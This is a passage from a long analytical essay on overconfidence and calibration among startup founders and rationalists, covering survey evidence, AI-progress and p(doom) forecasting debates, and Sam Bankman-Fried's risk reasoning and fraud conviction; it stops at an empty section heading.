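Danilovska, Klados and colleagues deliberately left out failed founders in *Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics* (2026). They gave questionnaires to 10,007 people between 2015 and 2017: 6,142 successful founders, 2,004 corporate managers and 1,861 people who hoped to become founders. They used the answers to build a 31-item scale with six parts, including "relentless resilience" and "courageous decision-making". The successful founders scored far higher than the other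 groups. The average successful founder scored above roughly 80% of the comparison group on the part with the smallest difference, and above about 96% on the part with the largest.

The researchers excluded founders who hadn't succeeded because they might succeed later. That's true, but without them the scale can't show what separates success from failure. If relentless people are more likely both to build a large company and to go bankrupt trying, the failed founders would have scored just as high. Success may also have changed how people described themselves, since it is easier to call yourself courageous after you've succeeded. The groups differed in other ways too. For example, 55% of the would-be founders were under 30, compared with about 5% of the successful ones.

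Another difficulty is that founders counted as successful if their company had raised over $1 million across more than one funding round, so the scale may partly describe the people investors like. Elizabeth Holmes would have qualified in 2015, years before a court convicted her of defrauding investors in her blood-testing company, Theranos. Danilovska and colleagues say that researchers still need to follow founders over time to learn whether the scale predicts anything.

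### Does overconfidence pay?

Hayward, Shepherd and Griffin argued in *A Hubris Theory of Entrepreneurship* (2006) that the confidence that leads people to start companies also helps cause those companies to fail. They use "hubris" to mean little more than overconfidence. A founder who is sure her first plan will work raises too little money and spends most of it on that plan. If the plan fails, she has too little left to try another.

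The theory explains how confidence could cause failure, but testing it requires evidence from founders who could have raised more money. The median business in Cooper's survey started with just over $20,000, which would leave little to fall back on. The owners may have thought that was enough, or they may have been unable to raise more.

Researchers have found some direct signs that overconfidence does harm. Canavati and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Upstream and Downstream in Entrepreneurial Cognition*, repeated Busenitz and Barney's study and also looked at how firms performed. According to Ilieva and colleagues, the badly calibrated founders and their companies did worse. This correlation may not be causal, since a founder who knows her industry poorly might be both badly calibrated and bad at business.

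The broadest evidence comes from *Overconfidence and entrepreneurship* (Kraft, Guenther and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 62 studies. It examined overestimation, overplacement and overprecision separately before, during and after a company's launch. According to a summary of the results in Smith School of Business' *The Curse of Overconfidence*, the only clear harm tended to come after launch, and usually only from overprecision.

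A calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a founder forecasts 100 customers a month, but an estimate based on her early sales is 60. Her forecast has a typical error of 30 and the sales estimate has one of 20, so she should give the sales estimate more weight and lower her forecast to about 72. If she thinks her forecast's typical error is only 10, she will lower it to just 92. If the company needs 80 customers a month to survive, she will then keep a plan she should change. Before launch, she had no sales figures to underrate, so the same overprecision did less damage.

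If that is the main danger, founders could follow some of Altman's advice without much harm. A founder can believe she is exceptionally good at running a company and still admit that she has little idea whether customers will want the company's first product. But Kraft's results don't show that early overconfidence is good for founders. Someone who overrates her chances may be more likely to start a company and then lose her savings. Also, a harm can appear consistently across many studies and still be small.

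Overconfidence might be useful when people would otherwise take too few risks. *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* (Burkhard, Sirén and colleagues, 2022) pooled 199 studies of chief executives and found that overconfidence can create value by leading them to take more strategic risks. The chief executive of an established company may be more cautious than its shareholders would like, because she could lose her only job while they own shares in many companies. Founders have already taken a large risk, so they may have less caution for overconfidence to offset.

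Another possible benefit comes only after a company has failed. Hayward, Forster and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond hubris*, argue that confident founders feel more positive emotions while they run a company, which helps them think flexibly and build good relationships. After a failure, they recover sooner and find it easier to attract partners and money for the next attempt. An overconfident founder could therefore be more likely to lose her first company and also more likely to succeed with a later one.

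Like the hubris theory, this is an argument without new data. Hayward and colleagues also see a risk that the people most likely to try again are the least likely to learn from their mistakes. They mention investors who prefer founders who have failed before because they expect them to know themselves better. In the Austrian quiz, experienced founders were more confident but not clearly more accurate, which gives this expectation little support. However, the quiz didn't separate founders who had failed before from those who had succeeded.

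The Utah study suggests why competition doesn't remove overconfident founders. They expect each extra hour of work to bring in more than it does, so they work too much. The extra hours raise the company's recorded profits and help it survive, but those profits leave out the value of the founder's time. The median founder believed that another hour of work would leave her $3 better off after accounting for the value of her time. After correcting for her overconfidence, the study found that she would lose $70. Yang and colleagues estimate that removing the median overestimate would be worth about $1,000 a month to a founder, a fifth of the median monthly profit.

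Testing theories about their business also raised profits for founders who mainly wanted profit and growth. Estimates of the increase ranged from about $300 a month to more than $45,000. Founders with other aims had no measurable gain. Better calibration may have caused the gains, but the founders could also have discovered better ways to run their companies.

### How far this applies to Silicon Valley

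None of the studies that measured founders' accuracy focused on Silicon Valley. The owners in Cooper's study mostly ran shops and service businesses. The median firm in the Utah study had two employees besides its founder and sold nothing online. The Austrian founders, whom Ilieva and colleagues found through incubators and accelerators, probably most resembled Y Combinator applicants, but there were only 92 of them. The two personality studies included many start-ups with outside funding, but they measured founders' personalities rather than their accuracy.

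Venture-backed founders may be more overconfident than shopkeepers in some ways and less in others. They often attempt harder things, which should make them more prone to overestimate their results but less prone to overestimate how they compare with others. Their investors may force them to examine their plans or encourage them to aim for something unlikely.

The definition of success also matters more for Silicon Valley founders than for most small-business owners. Cooper and colleagues noted that high-technology firms seemed much more likely to survive than most small businesses, but Danilovska and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1.5% of funded start-ups reach a sale or share listing worth $50 million or more. A founder who gives her company an 80% chance of success could therefore be roughly right if she means that it will still exist in a few years, but too high by a factor of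 about 50 if she means that it will reach such a sale or listing. An accelerator could test founders' accuracy by privately asking each new founder for the probability of specific events, such as raising more money within 18 months, and comparing the answers with what happened across several hundred companies.

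## Are rationalists better calibrated than other people?

Rationalists may be somewhat better calibrated than most people on general-knowledge questions, but nobody seems to have given the same quiz to them and to a similar group of outsiders. Few of them have a long record of scored forecasts about the world. There may never be a useful way to score their forecasts about whether AI will kill everyone, which is the question many of them care about most.

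Rationalists have at least tested their calibration more than founders have. In several of LessWrong's annual surveys, readers answered factual questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

### When was Thomas Bayes born?

Alexander ran the 2012 survey, which 1,195 people took. He asked them for the birth year of Thomas Bayes, the clergyman Bayes' theorem is named after, and counted a guess as right if it fell within 20 years of 1701. Respondents were about 34% sure of their guesses on average, but only about 17% of the guesses were right. Of the 110 people who were roughly 50% sure, 19 were right.

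Alexander called this atrocious. He then looked only at the 210 or so people who had been on the site for at least two years and had earned at least 100 karma, the points readers give to posts they like. Their results were just as bad.

But a single question is a poor test however many people answer it, as readers pointed out in the comments on *2012 survey results*. Bayes's famous essay came out after his death, when he would have been 62. Someone who knew roughly when it appeared, and assumed he was then in his thirties, would have placed his birth nearly 30 years too late. Everyone who reasoned this way would have made the same mistake, so their errors were correlated, as with the coin tosses in Dorst's urn example. The previous year's question had given encouraging results, and the difference was probably due more to the change of question than to any change in the readers.

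### Ten questions in 2014

The 2014 survey included ten questions on subjects such as the densest planet, a Norse god and the best-selling video game. The 1,141 people who filled in this part properly expected to get 4.79 right on average and got 4.40, so their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about four percentage points. Because they gave their confidence for each question, this gap combines overestimation and overprecision.

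They did much worse on some single questions. On average, they were 35% sure of their answer about the densest planet, and 18% were right. On the video game question they were 22% sure and 7% were right, and even people who were certain of their answer were right only 44% of the time. They were underconfident about the Norse god, with 75% confidence and 87% right. Alexander examined the questions one at a time and again concluded that his readers were badly calibrated. But examining single questions distorts the results in the same way as sorting the Austrian founders' questions by difficulty did, so the pooled figure is the better measure.

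To check whether large errors were cancelling out, a member of the site also fitted a straight line relating stated confidence to correctness across all 11,410 answers. Answers given with ten percentage points more confidence were on average 9.1 points more likely to be right. With perfect calibration, they would be ten points more likely to be right.

Even the four-point gap is uncertain, because ten questions are a small sample of possible questions. Leaving out the video game question would cut the gap from 0.39 of a question to 0.24. These figures count misspellings such as "Hawii" as correct, and stricter marking raises the gap to 0.54.

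The results also allow a comparison between casual readers and committed members. The groups in the table overlap.

| Group | People | Expected score | Actual score | Gap (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,141 | 4.79 | 4.40 | 0.39 |
| Active in person | 171 | 4.55 | 4.29 | 0.26 |
| Had read LessWrong's founding posts | 357 | 4.69 | 4.46 | 0.23 |
| Had attended a CFAR workshop | 91 | 4.42 | 4.27 | 0.15 |
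| High IQ or university entrance scores | 260 | 5.14 | 4.99 | 0.15 |
| At least 1,000 karma | 127 | 4.98 | 4.83 | 0.14 |

People with closer ties to the community were less overconfident, though the correlation was only about −0.09. Members with at least 1,000 karma were less overconfident because they knew more of the answers, even though they were slightly more confident than everyone else. People who had attended a CFAR workshop were also less overconfident, despite knowing slightly fewer answers, because they were less confident, as one would expect if the workshops teach self-doubt. However, with 91 people, a difference of a quarter of a question could easily be luck, and people who already doubted themselves may have been more eager to attend.

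Respondents who were more overconfident about trivia also gave a slightly higher chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, will work. The correlation was 0.12, which suggests a very weak link between overconfidence and some of the community's more unusual hopes. Self-efficacy, the belief that one can deal with problems that come up, had no reliable link with overconfidence. People can apparently have great faith in their ability to get things done and still judge accurately how likely their answers are to be right.

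### Who answered?

Anyone who visited the site could take these surveys, and nothing stopped them from looking up answers. In 2012, about half of the respondents had never written anything on LessWrong, and 8% had never heard of its founding posts. Alexander also knew people who had built their lives around the community but never took the survey. So the results describe the site's readers better than its core members, and leave out readers who dislike long questionnaires.

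The surveys also lack a comparison group. The Austrian founders' gap was 13.6 points, more than three times the LessWrong gap in 2014, but the founders answered different questions in a different format. They chose from three answers, so the lowest confidence they could report was 33%. LessWrong readers wrote in their own answers, and a reader with no idea could put 1% and be about right. This difference in format could by itself explain why the gaps differ.

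Nobody asked respondents how they thought they compared with other people on these quizzes, so the results don't measure overplacement, the error closest to a mistaken rationalist self-image. One hint comes from the 2012 survey, in which about a third of respondents reported an IQ, averaging 139, and about a third took an online IQ test, averaging 126. Only 121 people did both. Both figures could be wrong, because people with high scores may be more willing to report them and the online test was of doubtful quality. But even the lower figure is far above the population average of 100, so many respondents would be right to think they do better than most people on tests of reasoning.

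### A year after the workshop

Dan Keys, a researcher at CFAR, surveyed people shortly before they attended a four-day workshop in 2014 or 2015, and again about a year later. Of the 196 people who answered the first survey, 135 answered the second. Keys reports in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that they had become happier, more conscientious and more satisfied with their work, though they weren't earning more or working longer hours.

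Self-efficacy also rose, by 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 56th percentile of the original group. Participants rated their self-efficacy using statements such as "I will be able to successfully overcome many challenges". The increase was barely statistically significant, but a small randomised trial that CFAR ran in 2012 had also found a change in the same direction.

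Keys also measured calibration, and found no significant overconfidence before the workshop and no significant change after it. These results are weak evidence. To avoid practice effects, he gave each calibration question to half of the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. That left roughly 60 people on each side, too few to reliably detect a change smaller than about half a standard deviation. Keys could detect a small rise in self-efficacy because the same people answered those questions twice, but he would probably have missed a change in calibration twice as large.

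So the workshops may have raised people's belief in themselves, with or without improving their calibration. If calibration didn't improve, that would fit the charge against rationalists, but the added self-belief wouldn't necessarily do harm, because believing that you can overcome challenges is closer to Galef's social confidence than to being too sure of a fact.

The study also had no control group. CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and turn them away for a year, which Keys considered too expensive. He argues that most of the traits that rose don't normally rise in people in their twenties. But people often sign up for such a workshop when they feel stuck, and many would have felt better a year later without it. Participants also rated themselves, and they gave those ratings to the organisation that had taught them. The share who remembered a conversation about their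 own biases from the past week rose from 56% to 64%, but that could be chance. Friends were no more likely than before to tell participants about a fault they could work on.

One question had a right answer, so people couldn't do well on it just by rating themselves highly. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married, but most people say they can't tell. In the original psychology study, 14% got it right. Among CFAR's participants, 34% got it right before the workshop and 43% afterwards, though that difference could be due to chance. Among LessWrong readers in 2012, 46% got it right. Some of these people had probably seen the puzzle before. Still, these groups seem to reason better than most people on this kind of problem, and they did so before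 any workshop.

### Forecasts about the world

Quizzes test knowledge of settled facts, but the charge of hubris is mostly about the future. Alexander has the community's best-known personal forecasting record. Starting in 2014, he published predictions for the year ahead, gave each a probability, and graded them after the year ended. By his own grading, the share that came true was usually close to the probability he had given.

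This is better evidence than most public intellectuals offer about themselves, but Alexander chose the questions, and some were about his own life, which he could influence. A single year also gives only a rough measure of calibration. A perfectly calibrated person who makes 20 independent predictions at 80% confidence will get between 13 and 19 right about 96% of the time, so it takes several years of predictions to tell good calibration from fair. Alexander is also unusually careful, and he is famous partly because his judgement is good, so his record is weak evidence about the average reader of his blog.

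Rationalists often cite COVID-19 as proof that they had more foresight than others. They had worried about pandemics for years. In the 2012 survey, 31% of respondents chose a pandemic, natural or engineered, as the disaster most likely to kill over 90% of humanity by 2100, more than twice the share who chose AI. In late February 2020, the blogger Jacob Falkovich urged LessWrong readers to prepare for the new virus while many newspapers were still telling people not to panic.

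He was right, and so were the members who stocked up on food and stopped shaking hands. But they weren't ahead of the specialists. The World Health Organization had declared an international emergency in January, and on 25 February a senior official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said the virus would spread in America and the question was when. The rationalists deserve credit for taking such warnings seriously when most people didn't. That takes good judgement about whom to trust, the skill Yudkowsky says he used when assessing the Bank of Japan.

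There is also no list of the other things rationalists were alarmed about, so nobody can say how often their fears come true. A community that worries about many disasters will have worried early about whichever one happens.

Alexander drew a different lesson from the episode in April 2020. He recalled that on 20 February superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, had given only a 3% chance of more than 200,000 confirmed cases within a month, and there were more than 200,000. Even these forecasters had missed it, but he argued that nobody needed to predict the pandemic to prepare for it. If preparing costs $200 and would save you $5,000 worth of trouble in a pandemic, it is worth doing when the chance of one is above 4%. Someone who said 10% and someone who said 60% should therefore have done the same thing, so it didn't matter much which of them was better calibrated.

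### Who was right about AI?

People who expected rapid AI progress have mostly forecast it more accurately than those who expected little. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who co-founded an effective altruist careers charity, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

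Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, gives a similar example from a 2022 forecasting tournament. A group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and an AI did so in July 2025. By contrast, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026 has held up well. Williams, a philosopher, is sceptical of the more extreme predictions and uses "crazy" affectionately.

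This is a real success for people whom critics had called deluded. It also complicates the view that founders are overconfident, since the company leaders in Todd's comparison came closest to the truth. But these leaders had advantages that a Utah founder forecasting next month's sales lacks. They could see unreleased models, and their own spending helped bring about the progress they predicted. They may also have been lucky, because a group that always predicts fast progress will look well calibrated whenever progress is fast, even if it ignores the evidence.

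Forecasts of AI revenue, mathematics scores and coding ability can fail together, like a founder's predictions about one company, because they all depend on how quickly AI improves. The superforecasters' misses are therefore strong evidence that they misjudged the speed of AI progress, but weak evidence that they reason badly in general. In Dorst's terms, their low forecasts may have been a rational reading of what anyone knew in 2022.

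But the misses show that a good general forecasting record may not carry over to AI. Superforecasters had been right about many kinds of events, yet on these AI questions they did worse than people with a stake in the outcome. A rationalist who is well calibrated on trivia and yearly predictions could likewise do poorly on a question unlike any she has scored herself on.

### Direction and precision

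Williams separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. Many rationalists expect that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, quickly surpass humans at almost everything, and then transform the world. Williams thinks the best objections show at most that this will happen more slowly and unevenly than rationalists expect.

The speed of AI progress is much harder to predict than its direction. One common measure is the length of software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that AI systems complete half of the time. Williams cites measurements by METR, a research organisation, in which that length doubled roughly every seven months from 2019, and every three to four months from 2024. Two people who agree that AI is improving exponentially could still expect very different futures, because over three years the length would grow about 35-fold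 if it doubled every seven months and about 1,250-fold if it doubled every three and a half.

Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most people, and he was right that they expected too little, but his own forecast was also too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94% by September. Whether he was also overprecise depends on the range he would have given around his forecast. Someone who was 90% sure of a score between 30% and 60% would sound more expert than someone who was 90% sure of a score between 10% and 95%, but the wider range was better calibrated, though less informative.

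Bets on AI shares, such as those of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund, mix the two further, because an investor also has to be right about timing and prices.

The same problem affects *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. At the time, the writers described 2027 as the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. These claims are compatible. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and all later years together 65% considers 2027 the most likely single year but still expects it to pass without the event. An uneventful 2027 would therefore count only modestly against the writers, although many readers would remember the title as a failed prediction.

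### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker had doubted since at least 2018 that AI would wipe out humanity, and had called most such scenarios preposterous. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, arguing that debates are a spectator sport and reward clever put-downs. He wrote that he shared Alexander's liking for bets, but thought they should be about verifiable predictions, not about winning over an audience.

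Alexander (2026) replied in October, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, by pointing to predictions that had already failed. By his account, Pinker had doubted since 2019 that language models would get much better. In 2022 they both joined an argument about models that couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if it starts with two and someone adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would manage it, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 managed it easily. Alexander concedes that progress must level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect that to happen just below human ability.

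Alexander clearly has the better record on AI's abilities, but Pinker also objects to his estimates of the chance of extinction. In a long reply in November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) notes that Alexander has put this chance at between one in five and one in three. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, written in the novelist's voice, Hollis Robbins (2026) quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points". Robbins gives Pinker a point for that and Alexander one for defending calculation in general.

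In 2023, Pinker had already accused rationalists and effective altruists of starting from a few assumptions and adding "one dubious assumption after another" in a chain of abstract reasoning (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). Long chains deserve suspicion, but his objection applies only if disaster requires every step. If disaster could happen in several separate ways, each additional way makes it more likely.

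### Does a number for extinction mean anything?

People in the field call this number p(doom), for "probability of doom". The term became widely known in 2023, after researchers signed an open letter about the dangers of AI. It drew new attention in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) mocks quoting a p(doom) as making up a number because thinking about the details is too tiring.

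Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that when someone with Hubinger's job says 10%, the public takes it as an expert estimate. But nobody has observed AI causing an extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one, whereas epidemiologists who spoke about COVID-19 had an established science behind them. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, who in 1662 used London's parish records to estimate that about 36 in 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could check his arithmetic. Yudkowsky puts p(doom) between 95% and 100%, while Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, puts it between 10% and 20%, and no set of records could show which of them is closer.

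A defender of the number can reply that people use probabilities for one-off events all the time. Like Alexander's figure, a founder's 30% chance of success isn't a frequency counted from past records. It describes how strongly someone believes something, and it is useful because it commits them to a specific claim. If Alexander says 25%, others can compare that with his other beliefs, work out what he should be willing to pay to reduce the risk, and notice if he changes his mind. They can do little of this if he says only that "there is a serious risk". Anyone who decides how much to spend on preventing a disaster has also already treated its chance as large or small, even if they refuse to give a number.

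In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers says he doesn't know how worried to be, but reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives on average. That figure assumes a drop of 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%, multiplied by a world population of more than eight billion. If he meant 0.1% of a 10% risk, the figure would be about 800,000. Nobody can measure how much mathematicians would reduce the risk, so the calculation shows how much is at stake but not that their work would help.

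Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom) too, though he is famous for having a high one. According to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, one of his reasons is that the chance of doom depends on what people do. Suppose a woman thinks the risk is 35% if companies race ahead and 5% if governments slow them down, and that each course is equally likely. Her p(doom) is 20%, but that figure leaves out her most useful belief, that slowing down would cut the risk by 30 percentage points. Yudkowsky adds that people with the same number may expect completely different outcomes, and that most people have never had the basic calibration training that would make their number meaningful.

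*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a survey in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. This is good evidence that the worry isn't limited to rationalists or people selling AI. But the number of worried experts doesn't make up for the missing track record, because these researchers have no scored record on extinction either, and Todd found that AI experts had misjudged even the next 18 months of progress.

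The number expresses what a person believes and how she would act, but Pinker is right that its precision is mostly unjustified. If someone says 25%, a listener should understand that she thinks the risk is too large to ignore and well short of certain, but shouldn't infer that she could tell 25% from 15%.

### What a good record can support

Waiting will do little to settle the matter, because survival is only weak evidence for a low estimate of extinction risk, and nobody would be left to compare forecasts after an extinction. Suppose a sceptic gives extinction within ten years a 1% chance and someone else gives it 10%. The sceptic therefore gives survival a 99% chance and the other person gives it 90%, so survival would shift the odds towards the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1 (99/90). An observer who began by trusting them equally would end up trusting the sceptic's view 52% to 48%.

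The record of predictions so far bears on one part of the risk of extinction from AI, the chance that AI will far surpass humans soon. The other part is the chance that this would lead to extinction. Suppose that in 2021 someone put the first chance at 40% and the second at 20%, and thought AI could not cause extinction any other way. Her estimate of the total risk was then 8%. AI has since advanced much faster than most people expected, and the people who predicted this deserve more trust about what it will be able to do. If she now raises the first chance to 80% and keeps the second at 20%, her estimate doubles to 16%.

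None of the forecasts about revenue or mathematics tested the second figure. Reasonable people might put it anywhere from 2% to 60%, which would make the total anywhere from 1.6% to 48%. A rationalist who was right about AI's abilities deserves to be heard on that question, and has good reason to ask sceptics such as Pinker why their doubts about progress were wrong. But neither she nor the sceptics have good enough grounds yet to be sure of their answers.

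## What do the best-known failures show?

The best-known failures show that people who think in probabilities can still do enormous damage, but these cases are weaker evidence about self-belief than they seem. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, lied about billions of dollars of his customers' money. Leopold Aschenbrenner's investment fund borrowed so much that one bad month nearly destroyed it. Members of Leverage Research and the Zizians, two small groups on the edges of the rationalist community, acted on strange theories that others had often worked out for them. Dishonesty, debt and isolation also ruin many people who don't think highly of their own reasoning, so it isn't easy to tell what self-belief added.

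### Where FTX's money went

Bankman-Fried studied at MIT, worked as a trader and started a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017. In 2019 he opened FTX, where customers could buy and sell cryptocurrencies. He said he would give his fortune away, and he became one of effective altruism's best-known donors. FTX and Alameda collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a New York jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy.

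The U.S. Government (2024) described how the fraud worked in its sentencing memorandum to Judge Lewis Kaplan. FTX promised customers that it kept their money separate from its own, but it told them to send dollars to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, and Alameda spent the money. Bankman-Fried also had a colleague change FTX's software so that Alameda's account could fall below zero. When ordinary customers owed more than they had pledged, FTX automatically sold their holdings. It exempted Alameda from this rule and gave it a $65 billion line of credit.

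Caroline Ellison, who helped run Alameda, testified that she had warned Sam Bankman-Fried about two of his plans in 2021. When he wanted to buy back about $2 billion of FTX shares from Binance, a rival exchange, she told him they would have to borrow from FTX to pay for it, and he went ahead. That autumn he asked her what would happen if Alameda put another $3 billion into startups. She calculated that without certain cryptocurrencies tied to FTX, Alameda's debts already exceeded its assets by $2.7 billion. If the market fell and its lenders demanded repayment, which they could do at any time, Alameda could repay them only by taking billions from FTX's customers. She told him the new investments were too risky, and he made them anyway.

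### Double or nothing

Bankman-Fried had talked openly about his approach to risk. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, a Conversations with Tyler interview from before the collapse, the economist Tyler Cowen described a hypothetical game with a 51% chance of gaining a second Earth and a 49% chance of everything disappearing. Cowen asked whether he would play, and keep playing.

Bankman-Fried accepted, provided the second Earth was a real addition and not a place people would have settled eventually. He asked how anyone could know that these were the odds, but set that doubt aside because the question was hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that he would end up with nothing, Bankman-Fried replied that he might end up with "an enormously valuable existence" instead.

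The same game is easier to follow with money. Suppose a woman bets everything she has each time. After *n* bets,

average wealth = starting wealth × (2 × 0.51)ⁿ = starting wealth × 1.02ⁿ

chance of having anything left = 0.51ⁿ

After ten bets, her wealth is up 22% on average, but her chance of having any money left is about 0.12%, or one in 840. The average comes entirely from that one case, in which she has 1,024 times what she started with, because in all the others she has nothing.

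In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much of her wealth a gambler should stake if she wants it to grow as fast as possible in the long run. Because each bet multiplies her wealth, she should choose the fraction *f* that gives the highest average logarithm:

0.51 × ln(1 + *f*) + 0.49 × ln(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* is 0.51 − 0.49, or 2%. Someone who stakes 2% each time never loses everything, but her wealth grows slowly, typically taking about 1,000 bets to gain 22%.

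Kelly's rule suits people for whom each extra dollar matters less than the last, which is nearly everyone spending money on themselves. Bankman-Fried argued on Twitter that the world's problems could absorb trillions of dollars, so a donor's second million does about as much good as the first, and donors should therefore maximise the average outcome.

That argument is reasonable for a small donor who bets her own money, because other donors' wins can cover her loss, just as an investor's few successes pay for the start-ups that fail. But there is only one Earth, so nobody else's win can make up for its loss. FTX's customers couldn't average out their losses either, and they never agreed to the bet. Losing her life savings harms a customer much more than doubling them would help her.

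A perfectly calibrated person could accept Cowen's game knowing that she will almost certainly destroy everything, because she cares only about the average. Her error, if it is one, is in what she values, not in how confident she is. Overconfidence becomes a risk when someone has to estimate the 51%. If the true chance is 49%, ten bets reduce average wealth by 18%, and the right bet under Kelly's rule is zero. Nobody can estimate the odds of a cryptocurrency venture to within two percentage points, so a person who bets everything on such a small edge must be extraordinarily sure of her estimate.

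### Did he reason his way into fraud?

Caroline Ellison's testimony is the best evidence that Sam Bankman-Fried did trust his own reasoning. She said he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made it more than twice as good. Fortune (2023) reported her saying that he was a utilitarian who cared only about creating the greatest good for the greatest number, and that his version of utilitarianism had no place for rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal". On this account, he took the money because he calculated that he could use it better than its owners, which would take a lot of trust in his own calculations.

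Defence lawyers and prosecutors described Sam Bankman-Fried in similar terms, but for opposing purposes. White's *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that his own lawyer called him "an awkward math nerd" who thinks about everything in probabilities, which helped the defence argue that he had meant no harm. Prosecutors, who wanted a sentence of 40 to 50 years, replied that such a man would offend again if he thought the mathematics justified it. They also accused him of "hubris" and a "sense of superiority", but these were arguments for a long sentence, not findings by the court.

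Bankman-Fried's own statements don't settle what motivated him. After the collapse, he told the journalist Kelsey Piper, in messages he thought were off the record, that he had been giving a public-relations answer when he said people shouldn't do unethical things for the greater good. That suggests he sincerely believed the greater good could justify them. But he also told her that his talk of ethics was mostly a "front", which suggests he didn't care much about the greater good either. His accounts of his motives are also unreliable because he considered several different ways to present himself. Prosecutors found private notes in which he listed ways to restore his image, including "radical honesty on Twitter" and announcing that he was a Republican.

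People also commit huge frauds without any theory of expected value. To justify a long sentence for Bankman-Fried, prosecutors listed 13 people sentenced since 2005 for stealing at least $100 million through Ponzi schemes or embezzlement. Bernard Madoff took $13 billion. Russell Wasendorf, who ran a brokerage, took more than $215 million from his customers' accounts, much as Bankman-Fried did on a larger scale. Prosecutors gave no information about what the 13 believed, but the list does show that a fraud like FTX's needs no unusual philosophy. Bankman-Fried's philosophy could still have mattered, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though some people who never smoked get it.

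Judge Kaplan was unimpressed by the idea of "expected value", which he thought could just as well be called cost-benefit analysis, according to Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024). Coinage's *Inside the Courtroom Where SBF Was Sentenced to 25 Years* quotes him describing Bankman-Fried as a man who weighed the cost of getting caught, discounted by its probability, against the gain from getting away with it. Kaplan thought this habit went back at least to Bankman-Fried's time at Jane Street, the trading firm where he worked before founding Alameda. DL News reports that Kaplan believed Bankman-Fried knew his actions were criminal and regretted only "a very bad bet about the likelihood that he gets caught".

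If Kaplan was right, overconfidence might have been decisive. Suppose a thief would gain 1 if he got away with it and lose 10 if he were caught. The theft is worth it only if his chance of being caught is below one in eleven, or about 9%. He will steal if he thinks the chance is 5%, but not if he thinks it's 20%. But most people never make this calculation, because they wouldn't steal at any odds.

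Caroline Ellison testified that Sam Bankman-Fried gave himself a 5% chance of becoming president of the United States. Barring deaths and resignations, the country will elect at most ten new presidents in 40 years, so no more than 200 people could each have a 5% chance. As a billionaire under 30 who would put over $100 million into politics, he had better prospects than almost anyone else his age, but 5% was probably still too high.

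He still maintains that his companies had enough assets to repay everyone, pointing to Alameda's $500 million stake in Anthropic, whose value later rose to between $1 billion and $1.4 billion. In June 2026 a federal appeals court rejected his arguments and upheld his conviction. Courthouse News' *Second Circuit denies Sam Bankman-Fried’s bid to overturn FTX crypto fraud conviction* reports that the judges found overwhelming evidence that he had knowingly defrauded customers. White explains in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal* that somebody who lies to get people's money commits fraud even if he never meant them to lose any, so the later value of the investments made no difference. Kaplan had made a similar point at sentencing, when he said that a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins doesn't get a shorter sentence.

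The Anthropic stake is also weak evidence that Bankman-Fried judged risk well. It was a very good investment, but he paid for such investments with money that customers and lenders could demand back at any time. The stake would be worth far more two years later, but that didn't help when they demanded their money.

Bankman-Fried's dishonesty probably explains most of the harm, while his self-belief helps to explain why he kept going when a colleague showed him the numbers. If he had been honest but just as sure of his investments, he might have bankrupted Alameda and hurt its lenders, but he wouldn't have used the customers' $8 billion. A more realistic view of the odds, without honesty, might have led him to keep more cash in reserve or stop after Ellison's first warning, but the customers' money would still have depended on his calculations. He fits the definition of hubris fairly well,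 since he had great power and dismissed a person who could have corrected him.

### A fund that could be right and still go broke

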